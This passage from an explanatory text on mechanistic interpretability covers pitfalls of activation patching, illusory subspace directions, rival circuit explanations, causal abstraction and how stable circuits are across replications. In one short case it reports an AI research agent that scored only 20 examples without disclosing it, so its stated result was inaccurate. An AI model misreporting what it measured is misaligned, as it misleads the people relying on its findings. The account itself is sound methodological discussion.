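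Part of the compensation comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its answer. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, LayerNorm scales up everything that remains, including other heads' contributions to the same answer. This can happen without any component serving as a backup. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons whose output changed in a way that offset the loss.

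Both 2 and 0.6 are correct measurements of the head. The 0.6 is the drop that deleting the head would cause, which matters when deciding whether to delete it. The 2 is more useful for explaining an ordinary run, and it can be calculated without ablating anything. The residual stream is a sum, so each head's direct contribution to the difference between two logits is approximately a separate term. This calculation leaves out whatever a head does through other heads. In GPT-2 small, for instance, it would miss most of what the S-inhibition heads do, because they work by changing where the name mover heads attend. Path patching can separate the direct and indirect effects.

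### A patch that works through an unused direction

A component's output usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction within it. They take a direction *v* of length 1, measure how far each activation extends along it, and replace the base run's amount with the source run's:

patched = base + (*v*·source − *v*·base) *v*

One way to find *v* is to use gradient descent to search for the direction whose patch best produces the intended change in the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can select a direction that the network doesn't use.

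Suppose a component in a name-completion model outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the right answer is the earlier name in the sentence and −1 if it is the later one, but nothing afterwards reads it. The second would push the model towards the earlier name if it were positive, but it is 0 on all ordinary sentences. The source activation is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0), and the search has settled on the direction (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, that direction is about (0.71, 0.71). The source extends 0.71 along it and the base −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1):

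(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model moves towards the earlier name, as it would if the researcher had changed its record of which name is right. But patching either number alone doesn't change the output. Patching only the first gives (1, 0), but the output doesn't depend on the first number, and patching only the second leaves (−1, 0), because the second number is 0 in both runs. Patching along the direction (1, 1) works because it uses the difference in the first number between the prompts to change the second number, which does affect the output.

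A simple check would catch this example. Replacing the whole activation, (−1, 0), with (1, 0) has no effect, so it is suspicious that patching one direction inside it has a large effect. The component might still contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

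This problem can easily arise in MLPs because many of their internal directions have no effect on their output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers internally and compresses them to 768, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although that layer contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported the residual stream direction. The same mathematics may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it, since the edit can activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

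The developers of the search method, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. The test removes the portion of *v* that later weights cancel out and patches along the rest. If the effect shrinks a lot, *v* counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to a toy network from the original paper. For an input *x*, the network computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. But when they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the portion that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This increase is 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects the direction.

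But this counterexample depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to 1, the patch gives 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does rescale, and they say this would make the supposed illusion larger, but here it makes the illusion disappear. (The bad direction, (1, 1, 0), passes the rescaled test too, because this network's output reads only one direction. The example can't show whether the test works.)

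Their more general argument is better. Inputs make a layer's activations vary in some directions and not others, and there is no reason for these to exactly match the directions that later layers read. Even the good direction (0, 0, 1) lies partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't necessarily illusory just because part of it is ignored.

Wu and colleagues also question how well the illusion works in a real model. When Makelov and colleagues patched the directions they found in GPT-2's MLP layers, the model switched to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although it does the ordinary task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, and cite a success rate of about 85% in their own study of another model. The patches did shift the logits, but they seldom changed the answer.

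The objection still holds in a narrower form. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1). The output is 5, as intended, but only because the middle number is 2, and that number is 0 for every input. Patching the good direction gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce either, but the only mismatch is in the first number, which does not affect the output. To show that a network normally uses a direction, researchers therefore need evidence that the portion that changes the output also varies in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues would call the dormant route through the middle number a discovery about the network's hidden structure, and it is one for someone who wants to control the network, but it is a poor explanation of how the network does the task by itself.

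### How much the set-up changes the answer

Even when researchers patch whole components, seemingly minor choices, such as how to corrupt the prompt, can change the result. An influential study of factual recall added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and concluded that MLPs in the early and middle layers play a large part in recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated this on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and also tried swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

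They also compared two metrics, the probability of the right answer and the difference between two logits. The table shows the effect of patching at the subject's last token divided by the effect at its middle tokens.

| How Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

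Three of these four results suggest that the last token matters more, one of them very strongly, and the fourth suggests the opposite. They disagree partly because probability doesn't rise in proportion to the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2 small's two negative name movers. After Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by swapping names, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of at least 0.027. Patching one of the negative heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. They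 detected both heads when they used logit difference, which can fall below zero.

Results also depend on which word researchers corrupt. Most of Zhang and Nanda's tests missed at least two of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they changed the earlier "John" and "Mary" instead. Patching several layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. For five layers at a time, the peak was 1.75 times as high as the sum.

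Tests of a finished circuit have the same weakness. Miller and colleagues, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), found that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to how researchers ablate everything outside it. Their main example is the name-completion circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in terms of edges but tested by ablating whole heads. A head inside the circuit therefore kept all its connections, so the score may partly reflect connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit edge by edge. They also point out that the replacement values were averages for each token position over only about seven sentences per template.

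Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in real words where possible and preferring logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since each takes little computation once the model has run, and using narrow changes to the prompt when exploring but broad ones when confirming a circuit. These are sensible defaults, but Zhang and Nanda's experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and tested only restoring, not damaging. In 2026, Lan and colleagues still list the choice of corrupted prompt as a pitfall of patching, and ask researchers to try several sets of prompts and report how much the results vary.

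### States that the network never reaches

Random noise may give different results partly because it puts the network in a state that real text never produces. Zhang and Nanda found that on ordinary name-completion sentences, the name movers give the right name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" exchanges the names' roles but leaves this pattern intact. With noise, the heads give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads produced a score of only 0.49 after noise, compared with 1.04 after a name swap. Under noise, some metrics also made an early head that normally helps with the task appear to harm it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits their suspicion that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

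Ablation carries the same risk, because setting an activation to zero can disrupt later layers that merely rely on its usual value. Bereska and Gavves warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) that breaking a behaviour this way does not help find its circuit. Replacing an activation with its average is safer but has a similar problem, since an activation that is always −1 or 1 may average 0, a value it never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) therefore recommends replacing activations with those from another real prompt, which some researchers call an interchange intervention.

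Using real activations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After a researcher copies one head's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, the later layers receive a mixture that perhaps no sentence would produce. Researchers can check how those layers respond. If the name movers' attention after a patch resembles their attention on ordinary sentences, the network is probably still working normally. The resemblance was close when Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads after a name swap, though not complete. *reward-lens* treats zero ablation as abnormal by construction and directs users to read its results alongside those of a separate "divergence-aware" patching tool.

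Barez and colleagues recommend two further controls. One is to damage random sets of components of the same size, because removing any 26 heads might ruin name completion. The other is to measure what the intervention does to unrelated behaviours, using

specificity = (effect on the target behaviour) / (sum of the effects on all behaviours tested)

where each effect counts as positive. If damaging a circuit costs 2 points on name completion and 1 point on each of two unrelated tasks, its specificity is 2/4, or 0.5. A low value suggests that the intervention did general damage.

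A dormant route could pass both controls, because it may strongly change one behaviour without affecting the others. To detect it, researchers have to measure how much activations on ordinary text vary along the part of the patch that changes the output. In the two-number example, the second number is 0 on every ordinary sentence, so it does not vary, which shows that the route is dormant.

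## Ruling out rival explanations

Even when an intervention keeps a network close to its normal states, the result may fit more than one explanation. A tiny function, exclusive-or (XOR), shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two recipes for it:

recipe 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)

recipe 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

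| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output of either recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recipes take different intermediate steps but always give the same output, so nobody could tell which one a network uses from its inputs and outputs, even with unlimited examples. A question is identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would leave only one answer. Which recipe the network uses is therefore not identifiable from inputs and outputs alone.

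An intervention might show which of two explanations is right. Suppose one researcher thinks a neuron holds "A or B", and another thinks it holds "A and not B". They run the network with A = 0 and B = 1, save the neuron's activation, and copy it into a run in which both inputs are 0. If the neuron holds "A or B", the copied activation is 1 instead of the usual 0, and the output should change to 1. If it holds "A and not B", the activation is 0 in both runs, and the output should stay at 0.

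But the network may contain both recipes. Imagine two groups of neurons that each compute XOR, one by each recipe, with a final neuron that outputs 1 if either group does. Deleting either group leaves every output correct. When both inputs are 0, copying a 1 into the first group's "A or B" neuron turns the output on, as expected under recipe 1. Copying a 1 into the second group's "A and not B" neuron also turns it on, as expected under recipe 2. A researcher who stops after confirming one recipe would therefore miss the other. Either recipe looks incomplete only when someone tries to turn the output off by changing one group, because the other group keeps it on.

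### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The team searched it for explanations in two ways, corresponding to the two approaches researchers usually take.

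In the first, they started with the network's parts. They tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

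In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that implements it. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could use, and tested two by hand. Both fitted the network, in 159 different ways altogether, and each way got a perfect score on a test that used interventions.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one fit between a formula and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

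These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For one example network, the paper lists all 24 sets of labels for a single circuit. In some, a neuron is labeled an "or" gate, while in others, with the same cut-off, it is labeled a copy of the first of the two neurons that feed it. These labels differ only when the first of those neurons is 0 and the second is 1. That never happens in an ordinary run, because the first means "not both inputs are 1" and the second means "neither input is 1". An intervention could force this combination, but the search for labels used only ordinary runs. Of the four formulas that passed the intervention test in this network, one is recipe 1 and another, "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", is recipe 1 rewritten.

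The disagreements about location are harder to dismiss. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons could serve as "A or B" with a perfect score, but someone who wants to edit that step needs to know which neuron to change.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. This is mildly encouraging, since a language model uses the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers, but those layers are only three neurons wide, so the search was not much larger than the others. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That seems fair, although there is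 also no direct evidence that large models have even more rival explanations.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

The intervention test that Méloux and colleagues used comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires much more of an explanation than matching the network's outputs. According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to part of the network's internal state, and changing that part affects the output in the same way as changing the variable.

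Name completion is a useful example. Consider an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. If the first name repeats, the algorithm answers with the second, and vice versa. To test whether a model implements it, a researcher chooses two sentences:

base: "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to"

source: "Tom and Ana found a book. Tom gave it to"

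The algorithm normally completes the base sentence with "Juana". The researcher replaces the variable's value with its value in the source sentence, where the first name repeats, and the algorithm now answers "Kristi". The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the model by copying the part that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run. If the model also answers "Kristi", it passes for this pair of sentences. Over many pairs,

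interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) = share of pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's answer after the swap

A variable rarely has neurons to itself, so researchers first rewrite the layer's activations using a reversible function φ, the alignment map. They swap a few entries of the rewritten list and then convert it back:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(base activation), with some entries taken from φ(source activation))

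Gradient descent adjusts φ until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the usual version, distributed alignment search, φ does little more than rotate the activations, so the researcher looks for a set of directions that hold the variable. Wu and colleagues defended this method in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues over unused directions.

### What happens when the map can be anything

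Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits φ to rotations, and some researchers have found concepts that networks don't seem to store along straight directions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on φ, the test becomes too easy to pass. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, some φ gives a perfect score, provided that four other conditions hold:

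- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The second and third conditions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible φ can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variable from it. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map implements the algorithm whether or not the network does.

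A map may exist without gradient descent being able to find it, so the team ran experiments on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned to complete names, but a flexible φ aligned the algorithm with models of every size. It even reached a perfect score on models with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task. On another task, which is to decide whether two pairs of inputs are either both equal or both unequal, φ scored over 80% on a small network with random weights.

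Two other results complicate this. According to the theorem, an algorithm that merely stores the first input before calculating the answer should also have a perfect alignment, but it scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map wasn't flexible enough for it. In the name-completion task, the score was low when the team trained φ with one set of names and tested it with another. The flexible map had apparently memorised how to handle particular names, which wouldn't count as finding an algorithm in the model.

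Testing a map on new names and comparing the results with those from random weights are therefore both useful safeguards. The linear map does much better than the flexible one in the comparison with random weights. Its score on the largest model rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear representation, but admit they can't justify the inclination formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

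The dilemma in the paper's title is about which maps to allow. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks store information linearly, and may miss anything stored differently. But if they allow any map, a high score is very little evidence for the explanation being tested. Researchers designed control tasks for probes because of the same problem, and adding interventions did not remove it.

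### Specifying the questions and the candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a framework that makes these choices explicit. The researcher specifies three things:

- μ, a probability distribution over queries about the network, such as "what is the output for this input?" or "what would it be if this neuron were set to 1?"
- *E*, the class of explanations under consideration, such as circuits or linear probes
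- *D*, a measure of the error between two answers

The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error:

*L*(*e*) = expected value of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*), for queries *q* drawn from μ

If even the best explanation in *E* has a high risk, the researcher is considering the wrong kind of explanation. If exactly one explanation has the lowest risk (ignoring differences the researcher has decided don't matter), the task is identifiable. IIA equals 1 − *L*(*e*) when μ gives every interchange intervention the same probability and *D* counts each wrong answer as 1.

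The appendix works through a version of the "or" network, in which neurons *A* and *B* both copy an input *X* and either one can turn the output on. The candidate circuits are *A* alone, *B* alone, both neurons, and neither. *X* is assumed to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives each circuit's risk when μ includes only ordinary runs, and when μ is split equally between ordinary runs and four interventions that set *A* or *B* to 0 or 1.

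| Circuit | Risk on ordinary runs | Risk with interventions included |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| *A* alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| *B* alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit the ordinary runs perfectly, so more ordinary runs wouldn't distinguish between them. The interventions rule out two of them. For instance, if the researcher sets *B* to 1 when *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with *A* alone predicts 0.

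This is a case of overdetermination, in which a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. The remedy is to widen μ to include more targeted interventions. When some explanation in *E* is perfect on every query, adding queries can rule out perfect explanations but cannot create new ones. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, especially if a backup mechanism operates only on certain inputs.

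Underspecification is a different problem, in which many explanations fit because the class *E* is too flexible for the data, even if the network works in only one way. For example, many probes may be equally accurate. The main remedy is to narrow *E* by limiting how complex a probe can be, preferring smaller circuits, or allowing only linear maps in a test of causal abstraction. This helps only if the narrower class still contains a good explanation, so papers should report the limit as an assumption.

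A researcher can still choose queries or candidates that favour their preferred explanation, as the paper acknowledges, but the framework makes that choice visible. For example, if a study finds that recipe 1 fits best but its *E* contained only recipe 1 and one obviously bad alternative, readers can see that the result is weak evidence for recipe 1.

### Sparse autoencoders that find different features

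Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a practical example of underspecification. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random initial weights. In one experiment on Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 dictionary entries each shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained with the standard penalty on heavy use of the dictionary shared more features than SAEs of a newer design that fixes how many entries can be active at once.

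SAEs of different sizes also find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed something. This result alone fits the idea of a single true list of features that larger SAEs come closer to completing. But the team also trained an SAE on another SAE's dictionary, and it broke many of the features into parts. An "Einstein" feature, for instance, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary may therefore contain more combinations as well as more basic features.

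Two SAEs trained from different random starts might each recover a different part of a true list of features, so their disagreement is weaker evidence against such a list than it looks. But a researcher with only one SAE can't tell which of its features another SAE would also find, so it is risky to base an explanation on a single feature without checking whether it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

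An SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions, so choosing between dictionaries requires evidence other than reconstruction. Joshi and colleagues compare problems of this kind to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. Even careful looking or weighing reveals no difference, but a magnet does. For language models, pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts might provide the evidence needed. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from such pairs and, if its assumptions hold, provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

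### Two explanations of how networks combine permutations

Rival explanations sometimes turn out to be compatible. The best-known dispute of this kind is about small networks that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements of objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and has to output *ab*, the rearrangement equivalent to doing *b* and then *a*. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group.

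Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. A mathematical "representation" ρ assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). On their account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

score(*c*) = trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*. Adding on a clock face with a Fourier transform turns out to be a special case of this method.

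The evidence seemed strong. In the main network, the scores predicted by two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using those scores alone reduced the network's error on the test set. The table that turned inputs into activations could have used 120 independent dimensions but used only 17, exactly the number the two representations need.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, explained the same kind of network differently. A coset is a set of related rearrangements, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. If *b* moves object 2 to place 4, and *a* moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, then *ab* moves object 2 to place 1. A network can compute *ab* from enough facts like this, without multiplying matrices.

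Much of the evidence for the first account can't rule out the second, because the two are closely related mathematically. The larger of the two representations uses 4 × 4 matrices, and for this one the score simplifies to

score(*c*) = (number of objects that *c* and *ab* move to the same place) − 1

So a network that counts matching places gives the same scores as one that multiplies matrices. The other representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which also divides the rearrangements into two cosets. Both accounts therefore predict the pattern in the logits and the 17 dimensions. To decide between them, researchers had to look at how the intermediate neurons carry out the calculation.

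A third team, Wilson Wu and colleagues, did this in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025). They found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, used it to combine them into a fuller description, and turned that description into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Lan and colleagues say that both accounts were partly correct, but that differences in method made them hard to compare.

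The new account is stronger than the earlier ones because it fits the same results and also supports a guarantee. This is a harder test than a correlation with the logits, because the guarantee fails if the explanation leaves out too much of the mechanism. However, each network has only 14,400 possible inputs, and the guarantee fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks. The dispute is a good example of how to reconcile two explanations, but it doesn't show that researchers could do the same for a chatbot.

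Two teams can also reach different conclusions partly because they studied different networks. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts used different representations and learned them in a different order. Teams should therefore exchange trained weights before deciding that they disagree.

### When several explanations remain

Many researchers would choose the simplest remaining explanation. This often helps, since it removes circuits with parts that do nothing. But even for XOR, the simplest explanation depends on how simplicity is measured. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one operation, recipe 1 uses four and recipe 2 uses five. If "*x* and not *y*" counts as a single gate, as in the search by Méloux and colleagues, both recipes use three. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to pick out one explanation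 in their experiments.

In the network with two copies of *X*, a preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer. The smallest circuits that work are *A* alone and *B* alone. The two neurons are interchangeable, so neither simplicity nor any other rule that treats them alike could choose between these circuits. The only circuit that predicts the effect of every intervention includes both neurons. Simplicity is a better guide to which explanation to test first than to which is true.

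Realists might reply that better evidence will reveal the right explanation. *Dead Salmons* accepts that it may, but points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, since the evidence has to single out the true algorithm. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable when someone can describe an experiment that would distinguish the rival explanations, as with the two XOR recipes.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind won't help, though, and sometimes no experiment could distinguish the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. One could reasonably call these the same theory written in two ways. If two explanations of a network predict the same effect for every possible intervention, they too seem to be the same explanation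 written in two ways, and we don't need further evidence to choose between them.

*Dead Salmons* recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set instead of picking one. For the network with two copies, a researcher who had seen only ordinary runs would report that either neuron alone may be enough. This is more honest than claiming that *A* is the mechanism. But reporting the whole set doesn't remove the conflict between the explanations, because the circuits imply different results if someone changes a neuron.

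A set of explanations is enough when they all imply the same answer to the question that matters. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether deleting *A* would stop the behaviour. The circuit with *A* alone implies that it would, and the circuit with *B* alone implies that it wouldn't, so the engineer can't tell from the set. But if all 85 circuits in the XOR network included a certain neuron, deleting that neuron would break the network, because otherwise the remaining neurons would contain a working circuit without it. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, but an engineer can delete one neuron and see whether the behaviour stops.

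## Repeating, extending and reviewing a finding

An engineer who deletes a neuron learns how that affects one network on the inputs they tried. Other people can rely on the finding only if someone repeats the work and gets the same result. Repeating the work can mean several things.

| What someone does | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original data | The report leaves out a file, a step or a choice, or the code has a bug |
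| Repeats the study with new examples of the same kind, or with new seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) | The result depended on the luck of the sample or the seed |
| Extends the claim to other wordings, models or stages of training | The claim is too broad, though it may still hold where researchers found it |

Even rerunning an experiment can expose a mistake in how it was reported. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for the circuit it found. A second agent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. The first agent had scored only the first 20 examples and had not said so. The circuit was slightly better than reported, but the first agent's report was wrong about what it had measured. A successful rerun is only weak evidence for a finding,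 because a bug will usually produce the same wrong number again.

### How much a circuit changes with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how far circuits depend on the sample. They used three standard tasks (name completion, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than one in the prompt) and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. For each combination they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed. Statisticians call this the bootstrap. They then ran a standard circuit search, EAP-IG, on every dataset and compared the results using the Jaccard index:

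*J* = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them)

The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of the same size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, or about 89% of edges shared. Circuits from the two Llama models, one of which was further trained to follow instructions, were about equally unstable, and both sets were less stable than those from GPT-2 small.

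Part of this variation is in the network itself. When the team calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

The circuit found also depends on the researcher's settings. For name completion in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven versions of the search gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. One shared only one edge with the most typical of the seven, for a Jaccard index of 1/14, or 0.071. But all seven circuits were poor, giving a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts. Circuits that explain so little can be expected to vary, and the result is weaker evidence about a well-tested circuit like the one Wang and colleagues found. The index also counts every edge equally, so it can be low even if the important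 edges stay the same and only minor ones change.

Better methods can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG changes the input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, then adds the results. Suppose the gradient is 4 during a step in which the activation doesn't change, and 1 during a step in which it rises by 10. EAP-IG gives 10 × 2.5 = 25, while CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, because the first step contributes nothing when the activation doesn't change. Across separate samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. A circuit that changes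 from sample to sample may therefore reflect a noisy method rather than the lack of a stable mechanism.

### The same circuit on other prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on sentences that mention "Mary" two or three times before the model has to predict her name. The three-step algorithm should fail when both names are repeated. The table shows how far, on average, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the other name.

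| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit kept working, and did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. This cuts the routes that would carry information about the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Information about the second "John" still reaches them, so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two names.

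When the team searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads, and 92% and 85% of the edges overlapped with the original. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of the heads that matter but not of the algorithm they supposedly carry out.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They wrote variants of four tasks, one of which is to recall which object is in a given box. They then found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it also worked on the other variants.

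| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

They counted any drop larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some of these failures may be small, but others are not. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth object.

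A good score on a varied dataset doesn't rule this problem out. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, a single circuit in Llama scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Almost all the edges of the mixed circuit came from the two separate ones, so the search had combined two mechanisms.

Two of these studies seem to disagree about how much rewording prompts changes a circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that rewording changed circuits less than the bootstrap did, with an average overlap of 0.799. But Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence patterns for verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher looked at prompts one by one.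 Méloux and colleagues also didn't reword the verb task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in endless ways.

### Findings that held up

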